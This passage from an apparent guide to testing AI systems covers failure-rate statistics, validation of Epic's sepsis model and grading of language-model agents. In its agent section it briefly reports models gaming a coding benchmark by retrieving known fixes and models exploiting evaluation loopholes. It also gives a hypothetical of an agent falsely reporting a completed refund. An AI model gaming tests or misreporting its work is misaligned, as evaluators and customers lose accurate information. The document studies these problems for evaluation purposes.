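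The upper bound on the failure rate for the whole sample doesn't apply to groups within it. If 300 of the 3,000 requests are in Polish and none of them fails, the upper bound for Polish customers is 1 in 100. A shop that wants to promise them a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000 needs to test 3,000 requests in Polish without a failure.

The 95% confidence level is arbitrary. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, 99% confidence takes about 4,600 clean cases and 50% confidence about 700. Kaur would base the choice on how much worse it is to release an unsafe system than to delay a safe one. Suppose the shop thinks the agent's rate of wrong payments is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or half that, and considers a wrong release 100 times as bad as a needless delay. To justify release, a clean test must then shift the odds toward the lower rate by a factor of 100, which takes 9,204 cases. A clean run of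 3,000 would shift them by a factor of only about 4.5. The result is sensitive to the starting odds, which are usually a guess, but the calculation requires the shop to state how cautious it means to be.

The shop should also work out how often a good agent would fail the test. An agent that makes one wrong payment in 2,000 requests is twice as good as the limit requires, but has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 requests without a wrong payment. An agent ten times better than the limit would fail about a quarter of the time. If the shop plans 6,300 cases and allows two failures, the agent that is ten times better passes 97% of the time, while an agent at the limit still has only a 5% chance of passing. The extra 3,300 cases are probably worth running if a failed test would delay the release by months.

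### What breaks the calculation

**Related cases.** Testers often build a large test set by rewording a small one. If the shop writes 300 requests and rewords each ten ways, the resulting 3,000 cases provide much less information than requests from 3,000 separate customers, because an agent that handles one version correctly will probably handle the others too. Kaur recommends dividing the number of cases by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of cases in each family and *ρ* is how strongly their results correlate. With *m* = 10 and *ρ* = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the 3,000 cases are equivalent to about 1,580 independent ones, and a run with no failures supports a limit of roughly 1 in 530. This is an approximation, and Kaur advises modelling the correlation directly where it is large.

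A similar problem arises when testers run each case several times. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, in which Anthropic reported harmful responses on four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but counted prompts rather than responses. Readers therefore can't work out how often a single response was harmful, which is the rate that matters to someone who receives only one.

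**Unrepresentative cases.** The formula's bound applies only to the population the test cases came from. If that population differs from real requests, a test without failures sets no limit on failures in use, however large the test. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. Prompts within the benchmarks had a text similarity score of about 0.18 with one another and under 0.06 with the real queries. This difference is expected because people wrote the benchmark prompts to provoke harm, and the prompts may resemble real attacks more closely. But a clean result on them is very weak evidence about how the model will handle ordinary customers' requests.

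The shop may still want to test some kinds of request more heavily than others. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) shows how to correct for this by weighting each failure by that kind of request's share of real use divided by its share of the test. If Polish requests are 10% of real traffic and 50% of the test, each failure on one counts as 0.2 of a failure, and each failure on any other request counts as 1.8. The shop must know both shares, and it usually won't know them for a beta test, because the volunteers choose what to try.

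**Repairing the system and reusing the test.** Suppose the agent has 30 separate faults, each of which causes a wrong payment on 1 request in 10,000. Its true failure rate is 3 in 1,000, three times the limit. A test of 3,000 requests will expose about eight of the faults. The developers repair those eight, run the same 3,000 requests again and see no failures. By the rule of three they appear to have met the limit of 1 in 1,000, but 22 faults remain and the true rate is 2.2 in 1,000. The shop needs requests that the developers have never seen to measure the new failure rate, because the second run showed only that the repairs worked.

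The first run did give evidence that some faults remained unseen. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method, which he credited partly to Alan Turing, for estimating the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before. The method divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. In this example about seven faults would have appeared exactly once, which gives an estimate of 7 in 3,000, or about 2.3 in 1,000. The true chance was 2.2 in 1,000.

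Li and colleagues extend the idea to developers who check their results during testing. They calculate an upper bound on the chance of a new kind of failure. The bound remains valid however often the developer checks it, so the developer can stop as soon as it is low enough. When they tried the method on recorded sessions of coding agents, with every session correctly labelled, it took an average of 3,045 sessions to show that the chance was below 10%. That limit is much looser than any of the shop's, although the agents also failed in a great many different ways. The bound also leaves out kinds of failure already seen, so it is useful only if the developers have fixed those without introducing new faults.

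If the shop changes the rules for passing after it sees the results, it can no longer say how likely a bad agent was to pass. Suppose it finds two wrong payments in 3,000 requests. The upper bound is then 2.1 in 1,000, and the agent has failed. Someone may then suggest that 1 in 400 was always good enough, or that the payment service caused one of the two errors. Either argument might be fair before the test, but accepting it afterwards means that the shop would have accepted other results too. Kaur therefore proposes that developers register the kinds of harm, the target rates, the sampling method and the decision rule before they test.

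Repeating the test until the agent passes has the same effect, even with fresh cases each time. An agent exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing one test and a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. A shop that expects to need two attempts can plan for them by allowing a 2.5% chance of error in each, which raises the number of clean cases required per test from 3,000 to about 3,690.

All these calculations also assume that whoever marks the results recognises every failure, which is often untrue of language models' outputs.

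### When testing alone cannot settle a rare failure

The best-known calculation of this kind is about driverless cars. In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. They used the same formula as the shop, with each mile as a test case, and got 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

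That is the easiest case, because it assumes that nobody dies. To show that the cars' death rate was 20% lower than that of human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it existed, the same fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take around 500 years. More frequent events are much easier to study. Reported injuries happen about 70 times as often as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one, or about two months' driving, would be enough to show that the cars matched the human rate.

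NetChoice, an industry group, puts Waymo's total at 220.6 million miles with no human driver in *The Safest Driver on the Road Isn't Human*. Even if none of those miles had involved a death, the total would still be short of 275 million. Jones (2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion. Strigini points out that the calculation also assumes that the car and the way people use it stay the same throughout, but he says the conclusion is right for someone whose only evidence is how far the cars have driven without an accident. Kalra and Paddock draw much the same lesson and recommend adding simulation, scenario tests and pilot studies, though they warn that some uncertainty will remain even then.

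The shop's limit for data leaks is less extreme but would still take a long time to test. At three minutes a case, a clerk would need 150 hours to check 3,000 requests and 15,000 hours, or about nine working years, to check 300,000. A program that searches replies for other customers' names could do some of that work, but the shop would first have to measure how many leaks it misses. Testing language models at this scale is possible when a computer can mark the answers. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), some models made no errors in 100,000 runs on certain question templates. By the rule of three, even that result shows only that the error rate is below 3 in 100,000. In the same experiments, errors clustered on particular inputs, so testers who know which inputs to try can find failures with far fewer runs.

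Limiting what the agent can do often reduces the amount of testing needed. If the agent can search the whole customer database, the shop can only assess the risk of leaks by sampling the model's behaviour. The shop could instead put an ordinary program between the agent and the database that returns a record only if it belongs to the address that sent the email. A leak would then require the agent to ask for the wrong record and the program to release it. If the agent asks for the wrong record on no more than 1 request in 1,000, and the program releases it in no more than 1 in 100 of those cases, the combined rate is at most 1 in 100,000. To support these two limits, the shop needs about 3,000 tests of the agent and 300 of the program without a failure, instead of 300,000. With 95% confidence in each limit, it has at least 90% confidence in both. Engineers can also read the program's code,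 which gives them evidence that no sample of the agent's outputs could.

The 300 cases must resemble the mistakes the agent makes, or the multiplication will give the wrong result. For example, if a couple share an email address, the agent may ask for the wrong partner's order, and the program will release it every time because the address matches.

Permissions can reduce the other failures too. A payment service that refuses a second refund on the same order prevents most double payments, and the €200 ceiling limits the cost of those that still occur. Neither control stops the agent from granting a refund that the shop's rules forbid, because the payment is within its permissions. The shop still has to check for wrong decisions by comparing the agent's answers with the right ones, but a limit of 1 in 50 requires few enough test cases to make this practical.

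## Checking a predictive model's results where it will be used

A predictive model estimates something that later becomes known, such as whether a borrower repays or a patient gets worse, so its owner can compare old predictions with what happened. The Epic sepsis model shows that much can still go wrong. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells medical-record software, released version 1 in 2018 and version 2 in 2022. Both versions score each hospital patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and staff get an alert when the score passes a threshold. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2, and more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

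Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for version 1. The AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. The AUROC doesn't depend on the alert threshold, so it doesn't show how many alerts a hospital should expect or how many patients the model will miss. The hospital has to measure both itself, and it should check the test data and the labels first, because a mistake in either makes every later figure unreliable.

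### Hold out data by time and place

Developers often set aside a random fifth or so of their records for testing. With hospital data, a random split puts patients from the same wards and weeks in both the training and test sets, so the test measures how well the model does on patients like those it was trained on. It is better to train on earlier records and test on later ones, as in real use, and to reserve all records from at least one hospital for testing.

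*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on later data from the hospitals where the model was trained, the nine in the Mass General Brigham group. The researchers trained version 2 of the model on about 250,000 encounters (visits or stays) from January to May 2023 and tested it on 198,494 from March to August 2024. Because the test data came later, the results are credible for those nine hospitals. To learn much about how the model would perform at another hospital, the researchers would have had to leave one of the nine out of the training and test the model there.

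### Search for leakage

Leakage is a relationship between a model's inputs and the answer that exists only because of how someone collected, sampled or processed the data. It raises the test score but disappears when the model is in use. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, describe eight kinds. Some are plain mistakes, such as leaving copies of the same record in both the training and the test data. Others are easier to miss, such as choosing a model's inputs by looking at the whole dataset, which already uses the test answers. In one study of tissue images, the same patients appeared in both the training and the test data, although the researchers claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients. Another study used blood-pressure drugs as an input for predicting high blood pressure.

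Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 papers that had found leakage in a total of 294 studies across 17 fields. By May 2024 their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 studies in 30 fields. These counts don't show how common leakage is, because nobody drew a random sample of studies, and Kapoor and Narayanan call their figure of 294 a lower bound. They also reran published predictions of civil war, in which complex models had seemed far better than logistic regression, a much older statistical method. Once they corrected the leakage, the complex models were not substantively better. Publication in a good journal is little protection against leakage. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* mentions a cancer paper in *Nature* that collected over 600 citations before anyone found the leakage.

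To check for leakage, the hospital lists when each input enters the record and removes any that would not be there yet when the model has to predict. It also looks for patients who appear in both datasets, and confirms that the developers split the data before selecting inputs or filling in missing values. Kapoor and Narayanan provide a 21-question form for researchers, which a buyer could also ask a vendor to complete, although a vendor that doesn't know about a leak will fill it in wrongly.

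Version 1 of the Epic model had this kind of fault because its inputs included antibiotic orders. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a score that rises afterwards is no use as an early warning. In *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors* (University of Michigan, 2024), researchers suspect that some of the model's inputs encode what clinicians already believe. A hospital can test for this by discarding every score that came after doctors had acted. When Michigan's researchers did so in 2021, they got an AUROC of 0.63 (University of Michigan, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). Leakage can't explain the whole difference from Epic's figure, because the researchers also used different patients and a different definition of sepsis.

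The evidence on version 2 is mixed. Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis), and the AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.03. Dutta and colleagues counted only scores from before the first lactate order, and the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. A hospital that wants early warnings should run this test on its own records, since its doctors' ordering habits will affect the result.

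### Check that the label means what the user needs

The label is the recorded answer against which testers compare a prediction. Sepsis has no single agreed label. Dutta and colleagues compared one model's scores with three official definitions, using the same encounters each time:

| Definition | Main use | Share with sepsis | AUROC | Median time from arrival to onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 4.1 hours |
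| SEP-1 | US hospital quality reporting | 1.2% | 0.94 | 5.8 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 1.7 hours |

A developer who picked the sepsis definition after seeing the results could report either 0.85 or 0.94 for the same scores. Whether an alert is early also depends on the definition. An alert three hours after arrival comes before the typical onset under Sepsis-3 but after the typical onset under the surveillance definition.

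Wong and colleagues used Sepsis-3 too, and point out that it covers only patients who eventually got cultures and antibiotics. If doctors never noticed a patient's sepsis, the label is "no sepsis" and a correct alert counts as a false one, even though these are the patients for whom a hospital most needs the model. The hospital can estimate the size of the problem by having clinicians read a random sample of records, including some from flagged patients labeled "no sepsis". The problem is harder for the bank with the credit model, because it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

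### Test on outside data

External validation tests a model on data from places or periods not used in its development. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three such studies of version 1 of Epic's model, covering 922,754 encounters. The pooled AUROC was 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70), well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported from three sites.

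The eleven separate results behind the pooled figure ran from 0.54 to 0.72, so the average is a poor guide to any one hospital. Nine of them come from a single network of hospitals and the other two from Michigan. Wong and colleagues later ran version 1 in the background at four health systems and got AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84. Epic's range could therefore be reached in some places, but a buyer had no way to tell whether its own hospital would reach it. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports some clues from the nine-hospital study, where version 1 did worse at hospitals with more sepsis and at those where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once.

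Version 2 has held up better. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 for it, and Wong and colleagues found 0.82 to 0.92.

A model can have no leakage and still fail elsewhere. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the usual test data but behave differently in use. They made ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random numbers that started the last stage of training. The copies had similar AUROCs on the standard test set, but their AUROCs varied more on photographs from a type of camera that was new to them. The new-camera set was smaller (287 images against 3,712), which would add some variation by itself, but a statistical test suggested that this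 did not fully explain the difference (p = 0.007).

Two of the copies also had nearly identical calibration on the familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one. Calibration is how closely the risks a model predicts match how often the event happens. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 patients a risk of 20% each, about 20 of them will have the disease. The developer had no reason to prefer either copy based on the standard test, so a clinic with the new camera would have received one or the other by chance.

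A retrained model therefore needs a fresh test even if the data and code are the same. This matters more now than in 2020, because hospitals can fine-tune version 2 of the Epic model (adjust it by further training) on their own records, so each runs a slightly different model. Wong and colleagues compared hospitals but did not retrain the model repeatedly at any of them, so nobody can tell from their figures how much of the variation comes from underspecification and how much from differences between patients.

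### Test at the site

Local validation repeats the external test at the place where the model will work. Wong and colleagues did this for version 2 at four US health systems, using 227,091 encounters that followed its introduction. At each system, they used the score cutoff that gave a sensitivity of 60%, meaning that the model flagged 60% of patients with the condition. Their results also depend on two other measures. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the model does not flag, and positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition.

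| Health system | Sepsis incidence | AUROC | Score giving 60% sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 0.83 | 0.13 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 0.96 | 0.20 |

Michigan's positive predictive value follows from the other figures. Out of 10,000 encounters, 410 involve sepsis, and the model flags 60% of them, or 246. The other 9,590 do not involve sepsis, and the model wrongly flags 17% of them, or about 1,630. So

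positive predictive value = 246 / (246 + 1,630) ≈ 0.13.

Michigan had about 270 encounters a day during the study. At this threshold, the model would have flagged around 50 patients a day, of whom about seven had sepsis, and missed four or five others. About 87 of every 100 alerts would be wrong. An alert still raises a patient's estimated chance of sepsis from 4% to 13%, which may justify a second look or a blood test, but hardly antibiotics for everyone flagged. After dozens of false alerts, staff may stop taking the second look.

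The 60% also overstates the model's usefulness. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if a blood count is not yet available, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who already met the sepsis criteria by then. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. With them included, the model gave a usable warning for at most 42% of the hospital's sepsis patients (60% of the remaining 70%).

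The choice of patients can change the AUROC just as much. Dutta and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.89 for all encounters, but two-thirds of these were emergency visits by people who then went home, few of whom had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, who had about three-quarters of the sepsis cases, the AUROC was 0.75. A hospital that wants alerts for its wards should therefore test the model on ward patients.

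All four health systems in the table had fine-tuned the model on their own past patients. The systematic review *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* warns that strong results from a local dataset may depend on patterns specific to that site and do not show that a model will work elsewhere. This limits what a vendor can claim from such results, but it matters less to a hospital that tuned the model on its own patients, as long as the patterns last.

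Testing after the alerts have gone live can also distort the results. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the definition of sepsis, so the alert itself can make a patient more likely to be counted as having sepsis. Wong and colleagues found no change in the rate of sepsis after version 2 arrived, which is reassuring, but they acknowledge that this effect may have inflated their figures. Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to avoid the problem by first running the model silently, without showing its alerts to staff.

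### Decide what counts as one case

In the figures for the four health systems, each encounter is one case, and the model succeeds if its score passes the threshold at any time before sepsis begins. But the typical patient at Michigan had 93 scores, and each could trigger an alert. So Wong and colleagues also judged every score separately, counting a high one as correct only if sepsis followed within four hours. Michigan's AUROC dropped from 0.82 to 0.75. At the same threshold as before, sensitivity dropped from 60% to 25%, and only one high score in 69 was correct.

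In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found a much larger drop. They ran version 2 silently, without fine-tuning, on 31,951 hospitalisations at three Boston-area hospitals. The AUROC was 0.86 when measured per hospitalisation, with about six false alerts per true alert, but 0.62 when measured per prediction, with 24 false alerts per true alert.

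They argue that the usual method overstates the model's accuracy. For a patient with sepsis, it takes the highest score from the eight hours before onset and ignores any earlier false alerts. Patients without sepsis tend to leave quickly (their median stay was 4.7 hours, against 6.8 days for those with sepsis), so the model has less time to raise a false alert about them. The argument is convincing, but an AUROC of 0.62 may be unusually low. Tuttle and colleagues left out the first two hours after admission, calculated the AUROC separately for each later hour and averaged the results. Dutta and colleagues used a fine-tuned model and a similar eight-hour limit, and their AUROC fell only from 0.89 to 0.84.

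Hospitals often mute repeat alerts about a patient for several hours. Wong and colleagues estimated that muting for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts, though most of the remaining alerts would still be false. In Tuttle and colleagues' data, the same muting cut the AUROC to 0.53, little better than chance. They attribute this to early false alerts silencing later, correct ones. So the hospital needs to test the model with the muting rule it will use. It should count individual alerts if each one interrupts a nurse, and hospital stays if the model only adds patients to a list that someone reviews once a day.

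### Choose the alert threshold there

Lowering the threshold catches more sepsis but produces more false alerts. A hospital can't settle this trade-off by copying another hospital's threshold, because the same threshold can catch a different share of cases at each. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases with Emory's threshold of 37, while Emory would have caught more than 60% with Michigan's threshold of 14, but with more false alerts.

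One reason is that the score is not a probability. Dutta and colleagues note that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk, and fine-tuning can change what a given score means at each site. This probably accounts for part of the spread from 14 to 37. Another reason is that patients differ. Patel and colleagues compare two studies of another Epic model, which estimates the risk of death. Both studies used a threshold of 45. Among people aged 65 or older, the model had a sensitivity of 23% and a specificity of 98%. Among patients with metastatic cancer, the figures were 63% and 70%, presumably because very ill people score higher whether or not they die within the year.

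Even if sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the positive predictive value (the share of alerts that are correct) would change with how common the condition is. With Michigan's sensitivity of 60% and specificity of 83% but MetroHealth's incidence of 1.8%, it would be about 6%, less than half of Michigan's.

Good calibration makes a threshold of "10% risk" mean the same thing everywhere, although the number of alerts will still differ. Dutta and colleagues rescaled their scores to run from 0 to 1 and found an average gap of 0.05 between predicted and observed risk. That gap is larger than the 2.9% of encounters that involved sepsis, so staff should not read those scores as probabilities.

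To choose a threshold, the hospital can work out the missed cases and false alerts per week at several candidate scores and ask the ward staff which combination they would accept. At Michigan's threshold of 14 there were 6.6 false alerts for each true one, so alerts at that level are worthwhile only if catching one case early justifies 6.6 needless checks. It might well do so if the check is quick and done at the bedside. At a more sensitive threshold of 9, Dutta and colleagues' model caught 82% of sepsis cases, and staff would have had to assess 8.7 flagged patients for each true case. After choosing a threshold on one period's data, the hospital should measure its performance on data from a later period, because the threshold that looks best in any sample does so partly by chance.

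### Break the results down by subgroup

An acceptable average can hide a group of patients whom the model serves badly. Tuttle and colleagues give results by age at a threshold of 25:

| Age | Sepsis cases | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 54 | 35% | 99% | 0.87 |
| 34 to 69 | 445 | 59% | 91% | 0.86 |
| Over 69 | 550 | 67% | 68% | 0.75 |

The model missed about two-thirds of the cases among the youngest patients, even though it ranked them better than it ranked the oldest. Someone looking only at the AUROC would have thought the model served young patients best. It missed so many of their cases because the same threshold of 25 was used for everyone, and young patients' scores seldom reach it. A lower threshold for them might catch more cases with few extra false alerts. With only 54 cases, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 24% to 49%,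 but even 49% is below the figure for the middle group.

Sensitivity was similar across racial groups in the same data, at 57% to 63%. Wong and colleagues also found no sign that the model performed unusually well or badly by age, sex, race or ethnicity after accounting for how common sepsis was in each group. But both results depend on how sepsis cases were labeled. If doctors at some hospital were slower to suspect sepsis in one group and ordered fewer cultures, the records would show fewer cases in that group, and the model would not be marked wrong for missing the unrecorded ones. The sample of records that clinicians read should therefore include enough patients from each group to reveal this.

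Hospitals should also check results separately for each place of care. In Dutta and colleagues' study, the AUROC per prediction was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. A hospital with these results could reasonably turn the alerts on in the emergency department and leave them off in intensive care.

### When a site has too little data

Small hospitals can object that they have too few patients to do this. Patel and colleagues report that Epic recommends fine-tuning version 2 on at least 35,000 encounters. In Dutta and colleagues' study, the two smallest hospitals, which are of a type that mostly serves rural areas, together had 11,215 encounters in five and a half months, 102 of them with sepsis. If the two are about the same size, each would need almost three years to reach 35,000.

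One answer is to pool data. Mass General Brigham trained a single model on records from the whole group and then evaluated it separately for the two small hospitals. The AUROC there was 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 0.92), the same as for the group overall. This is encouraging, but it comes from one well-resourced organisation whose hospitals all use the same record system. An independent rural hospital would have to find partners with similar patients and testing habits.

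The hospital could also use the model without fine-tuning, as Tuttle and colleagues did, and save its data for the test, which needs far fewer cases than training does. With 102 sepsis cases, a measured sensitivity of 60% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. With 30 cases the margin is about 17 points, so the hospital could detect a very bad model but not tell a fair one from a good one. Running the model silently for longer, as Patel and colleagues recommend for any hospital, narrows the margin but delays deployment.

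False alerts are much easier to measure, because most patients don't have sepsis. A hospital with 3,000 encounters and 30 sepsis cases can estimate specificity to within about 1.5 points. It can also count all alerts within weeks, without labelling any records. If there are more than its staff could answer, it already has reason to raise the threshold or reject the model.

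## Checking the results of language models and agents

A hospital can compare a sepsis score with what later happened to the patient, but a shop has no such definite result to compare with an email its assistant has written. If a customer asks whether she can still return a lamp, many different replies would be acceptable, and a fluent reply with the wrong deadline looks much like a correct one. An agent may also misreport what it has done. For example, the refund agent can tell a customer that her money is on its way when no payment has left the shop's account.

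The shop therefore has to write down what makes a result acceptable and then choose a grader, a person, program or model that marks outputs as acceptable or not. A reply about the lamp might pass if it gives the right deadline, promises nothing the rules forbid and answers the customer's question. Splitting the standard into these criteria lets different graders mark different parts.

### Choosing a grader

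Most published tests use a program to check answers. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024 in *Measuring what Matters*. Exact matching, which accepts an answer only if it is identical to a stored one, was used in 81.3% of them and was the only scoring method in 40.7%. Model graders were used in 17.1% and human ratings in 13.0%, though the share with model graders has probably grown since. A program costs almost nothing to run and applies the same rule every time. But if the stored answer is "14 days", exact matching rejects "two weeks", and a looser program that searches for "14 days" accepts a wrong reply that uses the phrase about something else, such as delivery.

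A person can recognise a good answer that nobody anticipated, but people are slow and often disagree. When second reviewers reread 46 of the papers for Bean and colleagues, agreement between experts averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their questions about benchmark design were probably harder to answer than whether a customer can return a lamp. Even so, the shop should have two clerks mark the same hundred replies separately before it treats either clerk's marks as correct. If the clerks often differ, the written standard is too vague.

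A model grader can read thousands of replies overnight and cope with varied wording, but it can be inaccurate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) cites tests in which the accuracy of such graders ranged from near chance to around 80%. A model grader that doesn't have the shop's rules will also tend to pass a confident reply that wrongly allows thirty days for furniture, so the shop should give it the rule and the order record along with the reply. It makes sense to check amounts, dates and accounts with programs, check the wording with a model, and have people measure how often the model is wrong.

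### Judging an agent by its final state and its steps

An agent's main result is a change in another system. After an agent issues a test refund for a shop, the tester should query the payment service to confirm that it made one payment, of the right amount, to the right account, and that nothing else changed. The tester should then check whether the agent's reply describes what happened. These tests need a copy of the shop's systems that can be reset after each run, or the refund from one run will affect the next.

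An agent can reach the correct final state even though it did something unacceptable along the way, and only the record of its steps will show this. For example, an agent handling a refund might open three other people's records before it finds the right order. The customer gets the correct refund, but the agent has accessed data it had no reason to read.

An agent's steps can also reveal that a test measured the wrong thing. SWE-bench Pro tests coding agents on faults that the maintainers of real software projects have already fixed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis dropped the test from its rankings after some models copied fixes from the projects' histories. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the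 fix from the project's history or the web in 63% of the tasks it completed successfully. When Cursor blocked both routes, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

If Hyrax has reported this correctly, retrieval accounted for about 55 points of the original score, but blocking it lowered the score by only 14 points. The model could apparently have solved about three-quarters of the tasks where it used retrieval without it. The steps showed how the model got its answers, but Cursor needed the second run to measure how much retrieval had raised the score. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find that models now exploit loopholes in evaluations more often, which makes such checks more necessary.

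A short list of things an agent must never do, and a few it must always do, is enough for grading its steps. For instance, it must never open another customer's record, and after a payment error it must always check whether the first payment went through before trying again. A grader that requires one fixed sequence of steps will fail good work, because an agent can reasonably read the refund rules before or after it reads the order.

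The tester should also run each case several times. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on research into agents' reliability to argue that accuracy is a necessary but not sufficient objective for evaluating them. One agent might succeed in four out of five attempts at every request, while another always succeeds on four-fifths of requests and always fails on the rest. Both score 80%. The shop could make the second agent safe by sending the kind of request it fails on to clerks, but this wouldn't work for the first, which can fail on any request. There is little guidance on testing agents' reliability. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document on the website of Singapore's AI Safety Institute, excludes agents and refers readers elsewhere on reliability and test set-up.

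### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

An imperfect grader gives a wrong failure rate even on a very large test. To find out how wrong, the shop has experienced staff mark a sample of outputs without seeing the grader's verdicts, and compares the two. Sensitivity is here the share of faulty outputs that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of good outputs that it passes. The grader's flags consist of the faults it catches and the good outputs it wrongly rejects, so

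observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula and credits it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues use it in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) to estimate the share of correct answers, so sensitivity and specificity are swapped in their version.

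Suppose the shop's grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, and flags 3% of outputs. The true rate of faults is (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.88, or about 1.1%. Out of 10,000 outputs, about 114 are faulty, and the grader flags 102 of them. It also flags 198 good outputs, so about two-thirds of its 300 flags are false. If the shop treated 3% as the true rate, it would reject an agent that may well meet its limit of 2% for wrong decisions.

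It can't yet conclude that the agent does meet the limit, because sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate. With faults as the thing to be counted, it is

[ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² × *s*(1 − *s*)/*g* + *θ*² × *r*(1 − *r*)/*f* ] / (*r* + *s* − 1)²

where *p* is the observed rate in *n* outputs, *θ* the corrected rate, *s* the specificity measured on *g* good outputs, and *r* the sensitivity measured on *f* faulty ones. Say the shop tested 3,000 outputs, and its staff marked 200 faulty and 500 good ones to calibrate the grader. The upper 95% bound on the true rate is then about 2.4%, which is too high. If the staff mark 2,000 good outputs instead of 500, the bound drops to just under 2%. Marking more faulty outputs would hardly help, because *θ*² is tiny when faults are rare. Lee and colleagues suggest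 marking about ten outputs of each kind first and using the result to decide how to divide the rest.

Since there are only 90 flags, the shop could also have a clerk check them all and remove the false ones. The shop would then only have to estimate the number of missed faults, using a sample of the outputs that the grader passed.

The correction becomes unreliable when the grader is poor. The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. As it shrinks, small errors in the other figures cause larger errors in the corrected rate. If this grader had flagged only 1.5% of outputs, the formula would give a negative rate, which means that the estimated specificity is wrong or that faults are too rare for this grader to measure. If the limit is 1 wrong payment in 1,000, a grader that rejects one good output in 50 is of little use by itself, and a program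 that reads the payment records will do better.

Reusing one calibration for several models is also risky. Fiedler used two models to grade answers from two smaller ones, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject exam for language models. On mathematics, the better grader had a J of 0.64 for one model's answers and 0.67 for the other's. On biology, its J was 0.18 for Gemma and 0.53 for Qwen. In one comparison, a correction calibrated on a single model ranked the better model as the worse one, with apparent confidence. A shop that replaces the model inside its agent must therefore recalibrate the grader.

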